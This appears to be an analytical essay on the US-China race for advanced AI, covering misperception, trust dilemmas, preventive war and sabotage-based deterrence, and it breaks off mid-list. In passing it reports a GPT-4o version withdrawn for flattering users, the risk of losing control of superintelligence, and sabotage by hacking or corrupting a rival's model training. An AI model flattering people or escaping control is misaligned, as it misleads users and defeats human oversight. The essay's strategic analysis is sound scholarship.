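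In his essay, Aschenbrenner imagines impenetrable missile defences and factories producing millions of interceptors. Fearon replies that a country facing such defences could use missiles that change course unpredictably, launch nuclear underwater drones or smuggle bombs into the other country in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

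Fearon also objects to arguments that credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow. If AGI could control the minds of a country's leaders, for example, there would be no defence against it, but also no reason to trust one's own government with it. He prefers to start with what even a superintelligence could not do, such as know the result of a coin toss that a general makes in private to choose between two plans.

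Fearon's argument is persuasive about conquest, which is central to Bostrom's definition, but less conclusive about smaller gains. He accepts that AGI could help a country seize territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital, and he does not know whether it could help a country remove an enemy's hackers from its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems. Countermeasures also take time, and a country that expected to lose its deterrent for even a year would have reason to worry. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely, but he admits that in a severe crisis each side's fear of the other striking first could add to the danger. He is more worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons than about one great power dominating another.

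### Whether speed would make the race safer

Kreps argues that reaching AGI faster could make the world more stable. She believes the greatest danger comes from a long period in which governments know powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are, and that a faster, more visible transition would shorten that period. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI existed, governments could also use it to simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

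This depends on governments being able to observe each other's progress. Kreps assumes they could see signs such as test results and the scale of computing, even if companies kept their designs secret. She recognises that a country that opened up might fall behind one that did not, and that China might value secrecy. Her argument therefore supports openness more than speed, since a fast and secret race would leave governments just as uncertain, with less time to correct mistakes.

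Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger because it encourages companies and governments to cut corners. He reports that external testing of new models had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too readily. He also notes that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. These examples are good evidence of commercial pressure but weaker evidence that armed forces would behave the same way, since he expects military caution and bureaucracy to slow adoption.

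Brundage expects that as governments adopt more AI, the risks will include battles between automated systems that escalate before people can intervene. The Cold War powers spent years developing arms control and ways to communicate in a crisis, but AI could change the strategic situation within months.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if the winner gains everything, each government has a reason to launch an unsafe AGI before the other does, even when both know the risk, because only the winner would gain supremacy while everyone would share the danger of extinction. This argument holds only if supremacy is achievable. If rivals could copy the technology or deter its owner with nuclear weapons, a government would be risking extinction for a temporary lead.

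Kreps and Brundage both want governments to be able to check what others are doing, and Brundage proposes common safety standards with independent verification. They disagree mainly about whether competition allows this.

### What governments can know

Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI affect stability more than how fast it actually arrives. A president who believed that China was months away from disarming the United States could have a motive to attack, whether or not that belief was correct.

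Governments have few reliable ways to test such beliefs. According to *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (Il Quotidiano del Sud, 2026), Stokes considers AI harder to monitor than a nuclear programme in many respects. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, but the presence of chips, data centres, electricity and skilled engineers does not prove that a secret AGI project exists. China's interest in robots as a possible route to AGI also makes monitoring harder.

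Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead in AI. Large computing facilities are easier to find than software, and Brundage thinks they offer the best starting point for verification. But an outsider cannot tell from a building's size or power use what its computers are doing. One country may be renting a data centre in another, and a new training method can produce a better model from the same number of chips. Rendall and colleagues add that existing tests of AI are imprecise.

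Companies hold much of the best information about AI in the United States. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. An American president therefore depends partly on companies, some of which profit from the idea of a race, to learn how large the country's lead is.

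There may be no clear moment when one side reaches AGI. Stokes divides the contest into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to build it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases could blur together if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight. American and Chinese leaders might then disagree about which phase they were in, and one could think the race was still open while the other believed their own country had already lost.

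## How leaders' beliefs about each other feed a spiral

When leaders cannot measure a rival's progress in AI, their estimates depend heavily on what they think the rival wants. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways such beliefs lead to war. According to a course memo published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the two are similar in kind but opposite in substance. In both, a government chooses a policy because it wrongly expects the other side to comply.

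In the spiral model, two states mainly want to be safe, but each exaggerates the other's hostility. One makes the mistake of arming or making threats, expecting the other to back down. The other takes this as proof of hostile intent and responds in kind.

In the deterrence model, one state really is an aggressor, and its opponent mistakenly makes concessions in the hope of satisfying it. The aggressor decides that its opponent is weak and demands more. *War and Misperception*, a set of teaching notes on adambrown.info, applies the spiral model to the First World War and the deterrence model to the Second, when aggressors underestimated how willing other powers were to fight.

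Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, links misperception both to arms races and pre-emptive strikes and to the failure to prepare for war or deter an enemy. A government therefore cannot decide whether to be firmer or softer just from knowing that leaders misperceive each other. Tighter chip controls make both the United States and China less safe if the spiral model fits them, but loosening the controls has that effect if the deterrence model fits.

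A spiral can also occur when no one is mistaken. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds itself, and notes that a state may knowingly take a threatening step for its own security. American officials could understand exactly how a chip ban looks from Beijing and still judge the alternative worse.

### What would tell the models apart

The two models make different predictions about how a rival behaves, so in principle a government could test them.

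| | Spiral model expects | Deterrence model expects |
|---|---|---|
| Response to pressure | Countermeasures and greater hostility | Compliance, if the threat is credible |
| Response to restraint | Restraint in return | Further demands |
| Aims before the pressure began | Mostly safety | Expansion at others' expense |

The record on technology is mixed. China answered American chip controls with mineral bans and more spending on self-reliance, as the spiral model predicts. But Beijing's pressure worked in 2025, when Washington suspended its affiliates rule in return for rare earths. American restraint has produced neither of the expected responses. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip, China's regulator questioned the company about security risks. Beijing's aim of replacing foreign chips is older than the main controls, but it fits either model, because a frightened state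 and an ambitious one would both want to be self-sufficient.

The dispute over hacking is the best test case. Wang (2025), in *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics*, notes that the Obama administration indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014 for stealing commercial data. In September 2015 the two governments reached an agreement on conduct in cyberspace, and Chinese attacks fell sharply. Wang uses the episode to argue against scholars who see the technology rivalry as an inevitable contest for supremacy, since a China bent on displacing the United States would have had little reason to cooperate. The episode is good evidence that cooperation was possible, but it does not clearly favour the spiral model, because the agreement followed American pressure. The improvement did not last, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

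Both models may also oversimplify the two countries' motives. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network commentary *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China* doubts that either government's intentions are purely defensive. China could want chips mainly for its own security and still want to change the status quo over Taiwan. The right policy would then differ by issue, and a concession on chips would give Washington little evidence of what Beijing would do in the Taiwan Strait.

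Threats can fail even when they are firm and the rival believes them. Jervis explains in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence can misfire when the two sides disagree about how much harm a threat would do, and that one person may see as a reward what another sees as a punishment. A threat to cut off Nvidia's chips is less frightening to a government that has already told its companies to buy from Huawei than to one that wants Nvidia's chips, and may even help the first government persuade its companies to switch.

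### Seeing one's own moves as plainly defensive

Leaders tend to assume that others can see their reasons for a measure. After the October 2022 chip controls, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the United States wanted to limit China's military capacity and was "not seeking a decoupling from China". An industry expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier he would have considered such rules an act of war. Kot (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, compares these statements and notes that nobody has settled whether an export control is defensive or offensive. It protects a country's own technology but also damages its rival's industry.

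Chinese readers tend to notice the damage and suspect an intention to contain their country. Americans misread China's intentions too. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, acknowledges that Made in China 2025 and Beijing's investment in high technology made American policymakers more cautious about China. Chinese leaders would probably describe that investment as ordinary development.

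In survey experiments published in 2024, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek found evidence of this kind of thinking among the public in both China and the United States. They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other side's point of view, and found that its effect depended on what people already believed. When asked to imagine Beijing's reasoning, someone who thinks China wants to dominate the world may just imagine a plan for domination in more detail. Abbe's *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026), a monograph for American policymakers and security practitioners, also warns about the risks of relying on perspective-taking and of mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival thinks like oneself. Leaders have advisers and intelligence that the citizens in these experiments lacked, but the experimental results give little reason to expect empathy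 alone to end a spiral.

### Seeing the rival as more unified than it is

Jervis also argued that people see other governments as more centralised and deliberate than those governments really are. People know about the quarrels and accidents behind their own country's decisions but see only the results of another country's decisions, so they look for a plan that connects those results.

Kot collects evidence against this picture of both countries. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, found that China's AI regulations came from an iterative process involving people inside and outside the party-state, with the leadership only one part of it. Researchers attribute much of the Digital Silk Road, China's programme for exporting digital technology, to struggles among domestic interests. Hugo Meijer describes a long contest over technology trade in the United States among officials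 who wanted strict controls, businesses that wanted sales, and a "Run Faster" camp that wanted to stay ahead by innovating.

The American chip policy of 2026 would be easy to misread in this way. An official in Beijing who assumed that one person had planned both the H200 sales and the remote access rule would conclude that the United States had offered the chips in bad faith, while an official who suspected a split inside the administration might conclude that it had not settled on a policy.

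The belief in a unified rival is exaggerated but partly true, at least about China. Party leaders may leave companies alone for years, but they can still intervene decisively, as the order to undo the sale of Manus showed. American analysts therefore have to consider both what a company does now and what Beijing could make it do in a crisis.

### Worst-case estimates under secrecy

Officials who cannot see a rival's best AI models have reasons to assume the models are good. Analysts usually suffer less for warning of a breakthrough that never happens than for missing a secret one, which may get them blamed for a disaster.

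Discussion among advisers may not correct a leader's misjudgment of an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. In a large experiment by Kertzer and his colleagues, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. If cabinets behave like these groups, a president's advisers could decide early that China will never stop racing, and later discount signs that it has stopped.

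A government's decision to build superintelligence can depend on how likely it thinks its rival is to build it. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would take the smaller risk and go ahead. But if the true chance of a Chinese superintelligence were 5 per cent, going ahead would double the danger to the United States. Intelligence agencies have few means of checking which figure is right.

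AI may also make the evidence less reliable. Rendall and colleagues warn that hackers could compromise one side's systems without its knowledge, so that both sides enter a confrontation believing they have a good chance of winning. In a crisis, officials might face large amounts of AI-generated data, some of it planted by a third country, with little time to work out what is true.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to correct a government's mistakes. Kot describes how Xiaomi, a smartphone maker, and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, used legal pressure to get off the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon removed both without a court ruling. Some analysts suspected that the Pentagon had evidence against the companies but did not want to reveal classified intelligence in court. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the Pentagon had misjudged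 them or was protecting its sources.

### Taking more risks to avoid a loss

People often gamble to avoid a loss when they would not gamble for an equal gain. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between a certain gain of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. Four in five took the certain gain. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000, 92 per cent took the gamble, even though it lost more on average.

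Both governments could see themselves as facing a loss in AI. American leaders compare their position with the longer lead they used to have, while Chinese leaders compare theirs with a future in which they can buy or make any chip they need. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that fear of falling behind a rival could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. The three compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which illustrates the reasoning but does not show that officials now think this way about AI. Also, Kahneman and Tversky's subjects were choosing between hypothetical sums of money.

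*The Damocles Delusion* complicates the idea that fear comes mainly from decline, arguing that feeling powerful makes people see more threats. Among Russian elites, a sense of Russian power predicted threat perception more consistently than rival explanations did, and in an American experiment, rising power increased perceived threat more than declining power did. An analysis of American diplomatic documents from the Cold War found the same pattern in how officials wrote about the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. These documents are especially useful because officials wrote many of them for each other and not for the public.

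A lead in AI might therefore fail to reassure Washington, which would undermine one argument for seeking as large a lead as possible. However, one line of research measures how hostile leaders think others are, while the other measures how willing leaders are to gamble. Feeling strong may make a leader see more enemies without becoming more willing to gamble against them, and leaders may gamble when they feel weak even if they don't exaggerate the enemy's hostility.

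### When civilian AI looks military

AI makes all these errors harder to correct because observers cannot easily tell its civilian uses from its military ones. Kot calls the ease of telling them apart "dual-use distinguishability". When it is low, an aggressive state can hide a weapons programme inside a commercial one, and a peaceful state cannot prove that it isn't doing so.

Earlier writers explained the problem by the nature of the technology. A large AI model can switch between tasks, and the data and chips behind it have many uses. Kot thinks this cannot be the whole explanation because Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips troubles Washington far less than China's progress does. He adds two features of the country that has the technology:

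- **State-business relations.** If the state can influence private firms through shareholdings, cheap credit or party organisations, a foreign government will suspect that it can also direct their technology to military use.
- **Civil-military integration.** If the armed forces and civilian industry share technology, factories and staff, progress in one is likely to reach the other.

Kot then follows American export controls over about three decades. In the 1980s Washington was helping China arm against the Soviet Union, so the distinction hardly mattered. It became important after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 and the Soviet collapse, when the United States wanted to trade with Chinese firms without strengthening China's army. The United States therefore judged each buyer by the intended use. From 1996, American companies could sell computers to China without a licence if the machines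 performed no more than 7,000 million theoretical operations per second for civilian buyers, or 2,000 million for military buyers.

That policy depended on officials being able to tell the buyers apart. This was more plausible while China's private sector was growing and many state firms were becoming corporations. Kot thinks American hopes after the Cold War also led officials to overestimate how far China would liberalise. Misperception encouraged trust in this period, though it later encouraged suspicion.

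Under Xi, Beijing promoted "military-civil fusion", a strategy for sharing resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations on the Entity List for supporting military users in China rose from 132 to 712. Organisations listed for this reason made up about two-thirds of the additions Kot counted. He concludes that as Washington came to see more firms as tied to the military, it lost faith in checking them one by one and moved to controls on the whole country.

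The figures are better evidence of American beliefs than of Chinese behaviour. Washington might list more companies because more of them worked for the army, because it looked harder, or because it wanted leverage in trade talks, which Kot thinks influenced the Huawei decision. He also acknowledges that studying a single case limits how widely his theory applies. But his account explains why one Chinese AI company's promise not to work for the army would do little to reassure Washington, which also doubts that the company could refuse.

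The same test makes the United States look dangerous to China. Kot cites research finding that American public and private institutions are more closely integrated in defence innovation than Chinese ones, and that China has seen the American system as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s. American AI companies that once refused military work increasingly accept it. Each such change gives Beijing another reason to treat an American company's progress as the Pentagon's.

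### Fear of subversion through data

Wang finds a similar problem in data, where a government's attempt to protect itself at home can alarm other governments. His concern is subversion, hostile action inside another state to weaken it or change its policy. Data can help a foreign government spread propaganda, identify officials it might bribe or blackmail, and break into computer systems. When one government takes more control over its technology companies, others worry about what it could do with the data those companies hold.

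In Wang's account, the Chinese Communist Party had long feared that liberal ideas from abroad would undermine its rule. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed that Washington was collecting vast amounts of private data through the internet. Beijing then brought internet policy under a central body, required operators of critical infrastructure to store important data in China, and arranged to take small stakes with board seats in some technology companies. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had accepted such an arrangement by 2021.

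American leaders had known about Chinese censorship and surveillance for years without trying to drive Chinese companies out of the market. Wang dates the change to Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. American officials then began to see data as a way to subvert democracy, and extended that fear to China. Vice President Mike Pence argued in 2018 that "a country that oppresses its own people rarely stops there." The Trump administration restricted Huawei, tried to ban transactions with the owners of TikTok and WeChat, and launched the Clean Network, a programme to keep Chinese companies out of digital infrastructure. Beijing saw these measures as hostile and invested more in its own systems, including a digital currency that reduces its reliance on Western finance.

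Wang supports his claim that China's motives were defensive mainly with speeches by Xi about keeping the party in power. The speeches are reasonable evidence of Xi's worries, but a government that fears subversion can also practise it. Wang, who teaches at China Foreign Affairs University, accepts that China will probably use the principle of "cyber sovereignty" as cover while it continues to exploit the open internet for economic and intelligence gains. American worries about TikTok may therefore have been justified even if Beijing wrote its data laws out of fear.

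Chatbots raise the same worry because people tell them a great deal. An American company whose staff paste documents into a service hosted in China has to consider who else might read them. If the company instead runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers, the documents can stay there, though the company may still worry about censored answers or hidden flaws. A government that treats both cases as the same threat would restrict more than the danger of data collection requires.

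### The domestic price of compromise

Leaders who describe AI as a matter of survival make it harder for themselves to compromise. A president can more easily explain giving up some market share than bargaining over the country's existence. Trump has told Americans that whoever wins AI wins, so his opponents could describe any agreement to slow down as a decision to lose. Xi would face a similar difficulty if he accepted long-term dependence on American chips after years of promoting self-reliance.

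Kot describes this problem using what security scholars call the "securitisation dilemma". Calling a rival's civilian technology a threat helps a leader win support at home, but it may lead the rival to do the same and leave both countries less secure. The leader gains the support immediately, while the harm to security comes later and the leader can blame the rival for it.

Quek and colleagues tested one way to reduce the public backlash against backing down during the US–China trade war. According to HKU's *Faculty members* page, they identified "win frames", ways of presenting de-escalation that lead Chinese citizens to see it as a victory and punish their government less. But when the United States used the same frames, it could undermine Beijing's effort, even if the United States was the one backing down. If the two governments agreed to limit some AI training and both leaders claimed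 victory, Chinese citizens who heard Trump's speech might decide that Xi had lost.

Leaders risk political damage at home when they compromise, but they can still reach agreements. Trump has approved chip sales that many in Congress opposed, and both governments presented the Busan truce to their publics without serious political damage. A leader with a reputation for toughness may find compromise easier, as Richard Nixon did when he opened relations with China. But the APLN commentary argues that officials in neither country sufficiently control the forces they stir up for political gain.

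### A trust game

A simple game shows how these beliefs can produce a race that neither side wants. Each government chooses to restrain its AI programme or to race. The illustrative numbers below show how much the first government values each result. The second government has the same preferences.

| First government's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | S |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

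In what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, both governments prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. A government that was sure its rival would hold back would do the same. If it expected its rival to race, it would race too, as long as holding back alone would be worse for it than both racing. Katzke and Futerman think this describes a race to superintelligence better than the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

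Let *p* be the chance, in the first government's estimate, that the rival will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + S(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*). Restraint is at least as good when

*p* ≥ (1 − S) / (2 − S).

If holding back alone would be only disappointing (S = 0), the government needs to be 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold back too. If its leaders believe that coming second would be a catastrophe (S = −8), they need to be 90 per cent confident. Suppose both countries' leaders believe this and are 80 per cent sure that the other side will hold back. Each side then expects a payoff of 2.6 from racing and only 1.6 from holding back. Both race and end up with 1, although both wanted mutual restraint and thought it likely.

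Each error described above changes a number in this game. A government that sees its own moves as harmless and its rival's as part of a plan will underestimate *p*. Worst-case estimates lower *p* further, and fear of a decisive loss lowers S. Domestic politics can change the game itself. If any restraint hurts leaders politically and so lowers their payoff by 1.5, mutual restraint is worth only 2.5 to them, less than the 3 they would get by racing alone. With S at or below zero, racing is the better choice however much they trust the rival.

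Fear of the race itself has the opposite effect. If leaders thought that mutual racing would probably end in war or loss of control, they might value it at −4 instead of 1. With S still at −8, the confidence they need in the rival's restraint falls from 90 to 80 per cent. If they considered a race just as catastrophic as losing one, they would choose restraint if there were any chance the rival would too. Katzke and Futerman rely on this kind of argument. Its weak point is the assumption that governments prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. A leader who expected to win safely and keep the gains would value racing alone above 4 and face a prisoner's dilemma.

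The example leaves out much of what governments do. They choose how fast to race as well as whether to race, they can change course after seeing what the rival does, and the two may value the results very differently. The game also treats each country as one player, but American companies could keep racing each other after their government decided to hold back. And *p* isn't fixed, because Beijing's willingness to hold back depends on what it expects from Washington.

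Governments can also use inspections to gather information and raise *p*, at some risk to their own secrets. An inspector sent to confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model might also learn how the armed forces use its computers. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than AI in general, because a project to build it would look different from most civilian work and would not yet be part of the economy. Kot's findings suggest this may be too optimistic for China, because American officials already doubt they can tell Chinese commercial projects from state ones.

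The game also leaves out the use of force. A leader convinced that the rival was racing and that coming second would be catastrophic might consider sabotaging or attacking the rival's AI programme instead of trying to outrun it.

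## When fear of falling behind becomes a reason to attack

A government that expects its rival to race for advanced AI can try to stop the rival's programme by force. This would be a preventive attack, meant to keep the rival from becoming stronger later, whereas in a pre-emptive attack the attacker thinks the rival is about to strike. According to Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a declining state starts a preventive war when it prefers a destructive war on good terms now to a peace on bad terms later. An attack on an AI programme could involve bombing data centres or secretly corrupting the software that trains a model.

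### The commitment problem

War wastes lives and money, so two governments that could foresee its result would both gain by agreeing to that result without fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to agree. Governments may misjudge each other because each has reason to exaggerate its strength. They may also face a commitment problem, because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Even if it offers generous terms sincerely, no court will enforce them once it could get more by threatening war. Its rival may therefore fight while it still has a fair chance of winning.

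Robert Powell developed this argument in 2006. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his work as a standard example of how a shift in power can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other. Inspections and hotlines can prevent wars that start from ignorance, but they don't remove this motive. The shift has to be large and fast, because if power moves slowly, the two sides can adjust their bargain a little each year, and waiting never leaves the declining state worse off than fighting would.

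### A worked case

Suppose two states, one of them declining, divide something worth 1 every year, and each values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain now. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, and the winner of a war takes all of it. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5 and would lose 4.5 through the fighting itself, so war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4.5 = 0.5 to it.

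To buy peace this year, the rising state can offer at most the whole of this year's unit. From next year it will be stronger, and will offer only what it takes to stop the declining state from fighting. If *p* is the declining state's chance of winning next year, fighting then is worth 10*p* − 4.5. Let W be the worst thing that can happen to the declining state in peacetime. Peace is then worth

1 + 0.9 × (the larger of 10*p* − 4.5 and W).

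If W is 0, the declining state could lose everything in dispute but nothing more. Peace is then worth at least 1, so the state never attacks, however weak it expects to become. Suppose instead that its leaders believe losing the competition would mean subjugation, which they value at −5. If their chance of winning is about to fall to 0.05, fighting next year is worth −4 and peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.6. War now is better, so they attack. If the chance will fall only to 0.45, fighting next year is worth 0 and peace is worth 1, so they don't attack even though they dread subjugation just as much.

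With these numbers, a state attacks only if it both fears for its survival and expects a large shift. Officials who describe AI as a matter of survival in effect lower W, and those who say the first country to build AGI will win everything in effect lower *p*.

Leaders need not be certain of the shift to attack. Suppose they think there is a probability *q* that their chance of winning will drop to 0.05, and that otherwise it will drop only to 0.45. Peace is then worth 1 − 3.6*q*, and they attack if *q* is more than about 14 per cent. The official who gave each of the six claims behind decisive advantage a 70 per cent chance, and so gave all six together about 12 per cent, would narrowly decide against attacking.

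The harm a state would suffer by fighting also matters. If that harm were 3 instead of 4.5, war now would be worth 2, and the state would attack to avoid a large loss of influence even if it did not fear subjugation. A war between nuclear powers would do the attacker extreme harm, but a cyberattack would do it little harm. A government might therefore sabotage a rival's AI for reasons that would never lead it to war.

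A believable promise not to subjugate the declining state would prevent the war in this example, because peace would again be worth 1 to that state even if the rising state took everything else. It would also spare the rising state the losses of a war, but nobody could make the rising state keep its promise.

The example assumes that a war settles the matter permanently. An attack on data centres would more likely delay a programme than end it, which makes attacking less attractive than it appears from these figures.

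### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI in their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assume that rapid progress continues and ask what this would mean for peace, without trying to settle whether AGI is technically possible. In issue 430 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes at length from a version that RAND published, which sets out four variables.

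The first variable is how large and sudden a government expects the shift in the balance of power to be. If companies and armed forces take years to put AGI to use, a government that is behind can expect to catch up. It has less reason to wait if it thinks AI will improve itself and quickly change the military balance.

Leaders also have to judge whether an attack would work. Missiles could destroy a data centre, but the rival would keep its engineers and perhaps a copy of the model somewhere else. A three-month delay would be of little use to the attacker unless it could use that time to catch up or force a negotiation.

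The third variable is how much a country stands to lose by acting, which differs greatly between methods. Restricting chip sales costs the exporting country some revenue and invites economic retaliation. A secret intrusion into a rival's computers could cause a diplomatic crisis if discovered, and a missile strike could start a general war.

Finally, leaders consider whether conflict with the rival is inevitable. They may expect a war, or excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger. These expectations help explain why some large shifts in power are peaceful. Around 1900 Britain let the United States overtake it without a fight, partly because British leaders did not expect the Americans to threaten Britain's survival. Few leaders in Washington or Beijing are as unworried about each other.

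RAND finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages". The danger grows if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever adopts AGI first. Americans who want to race to AGI hold much the same beliefs. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because telling leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to use force, but keeping them ignorant is hard to defend.

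Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This may be because a country with AGI would have seen what the technology can do, while a country without it would have to rely on forecasts. The country with AGI might also expect its new weapons to protect it from retaliation. If the finding is right, the leading country could be a greater danger than the one falling behind, and Americans who worry only about a desperate China are overlooking the risk that the United States would attack.

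### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They say the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. But if China and Russia understand this too, they will see an American project as a threat to their existence. They will also know that they have to act before it succeeds, because a decisive advantage would leave them unable to deter the United States afterwards.

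The paper describes three situations in which a state could race without much risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do, which contradicts the second assumption. The state might keep its project secret, which is hard because the project needs vast computing power. Or its rivals might believe they could win the race themselves, in which case victory is not assured.

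The third situation is close to the present one. The best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones, so China has more reason to keep competing than to attack. By the same logic, a growing American lead would be more dangerous than a narrow one. This counts against the goal of "as large of a lead as possible", unless the lead can become so large that nobody can do anything about it.

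Katzke and Futerman accept that an attack which provoked full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as an American superintelligence. But they think a rival might bet on a limited attack, using hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, because Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war. They note that Russian military planners have recently raised the idea of limited nuclear strikes. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, though its recent build-up has cast some doubt on this. Non-nuclear methods could even make an attack more likely, since leaders might think they carry less risk of full retaliation.

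The argument is sound as a reply to people who hold both assumptions, which is all Katzke and Futerman claim. It is less useful as a forecast, because governments are unsure what superintelligence could do. It also shows that a rival would have a motive to attack, but not that the rival could destroy enough of the project to matter.

### Fear of being trampled

Patell and Guest look at the same danger from the point of view of a country that fears American AI. The worst such a country might expect is what they call "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive advantage to undermine that country's survival. They think a decisive advantage may be impossible, but a government that believed one was possible might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

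American companies, not the American government, are building the most advanced AI. But Patell and Guest argue that the government can buy what it needs from these companies, and that foreign governments may exaggerate how close the companies are to it. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success with AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

The United States could promise not to abuse its advantage over other countries, but two problems make such a promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the penalties that make an American president keep a promise today might mean little once the country had become far richer and stronger than all others. Other states ordinarily punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant country might no longer need their cooperation. American voters might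 not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary either, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. An aggressive government could also make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it.

The second is the type shift problem, which concerns changes in who governs and what they want. China might believe that the current US president does not want to overthrow the Communist Party and still worry about the next president. It might also expect power to change the people who hold it.

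Patell and Guest think a rival cannot be fully reassured if it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. But a rival is unlikely to be certain. It may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one for trampling. If Chinese leaders gave each of these three conditions an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, the probability of all three would be 12.5 per cent. In the worked case above, the state attacks only if that probability is more than about 14 per cent, so it would hold back. If the leaders instead put the chance that the United States would use its advantage for trampling at 60 per cent, the combined probability would rise to 15 per cent and they would attack. A partly convincing promise could therefore prevent a war when a government is close to the threshold.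 It could also be enough if the rival expected to catch up in a few years, because the promise would only have to hold until then.

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks finding credible ways to promise not to misuse superintelligence may do more than anything else to reduce the risk of war over AI. He suggests better lie detection might help by showing whether leaders intend to honour a treaty. Openness about AI programmes could help too, but he warns that seeing how far a rival had got might make a country more afraid.

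### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have little trust in promises and want to keep the peace by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any country that sought sole dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. They argue against an American attempt to gain a monopoly, although Schmidt had chaired the commission that warned Congress about Chinese AI and Wang had told Trump two months earlier that America must win the AI war.

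Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a government would fear a rival's superintelligence project whether it succeeded or failed. If the rival kept control of its superintelligence, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. In either case, sabotage might seem safer than waiting. An AI weapon could cause this fear without defeating nuclear deterrence. They describe a "subnuclear" form of dominance, in which a country could, for example, suddenly destroy a rival's power grid and other infrastructure by cyberattack while the rival's nuclear missiles still worked.

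Large data centres are relatively easy to damage, so the three authors think MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China. They criticise the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because satellites could easily spot a huge compound in the American desert, and China would not wait for the project to succeed. They also reject voluntary pauses in AI development, because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger a pause, and nobody could verify that they had stopped developing them.

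They recognise that the arrangement could be unstable and suggest several precautions. Governments should tell each other in advance how their responses would escalate, so that neither mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They should put data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They should also let each other see some of what happens inside the data centres, because a government that can see nothing may assume the worst.

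### How sabotage might work

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists what China might do to an American superintelligence project, from the mildest step to the most severe:

1. Hack data centres and the training of new models.
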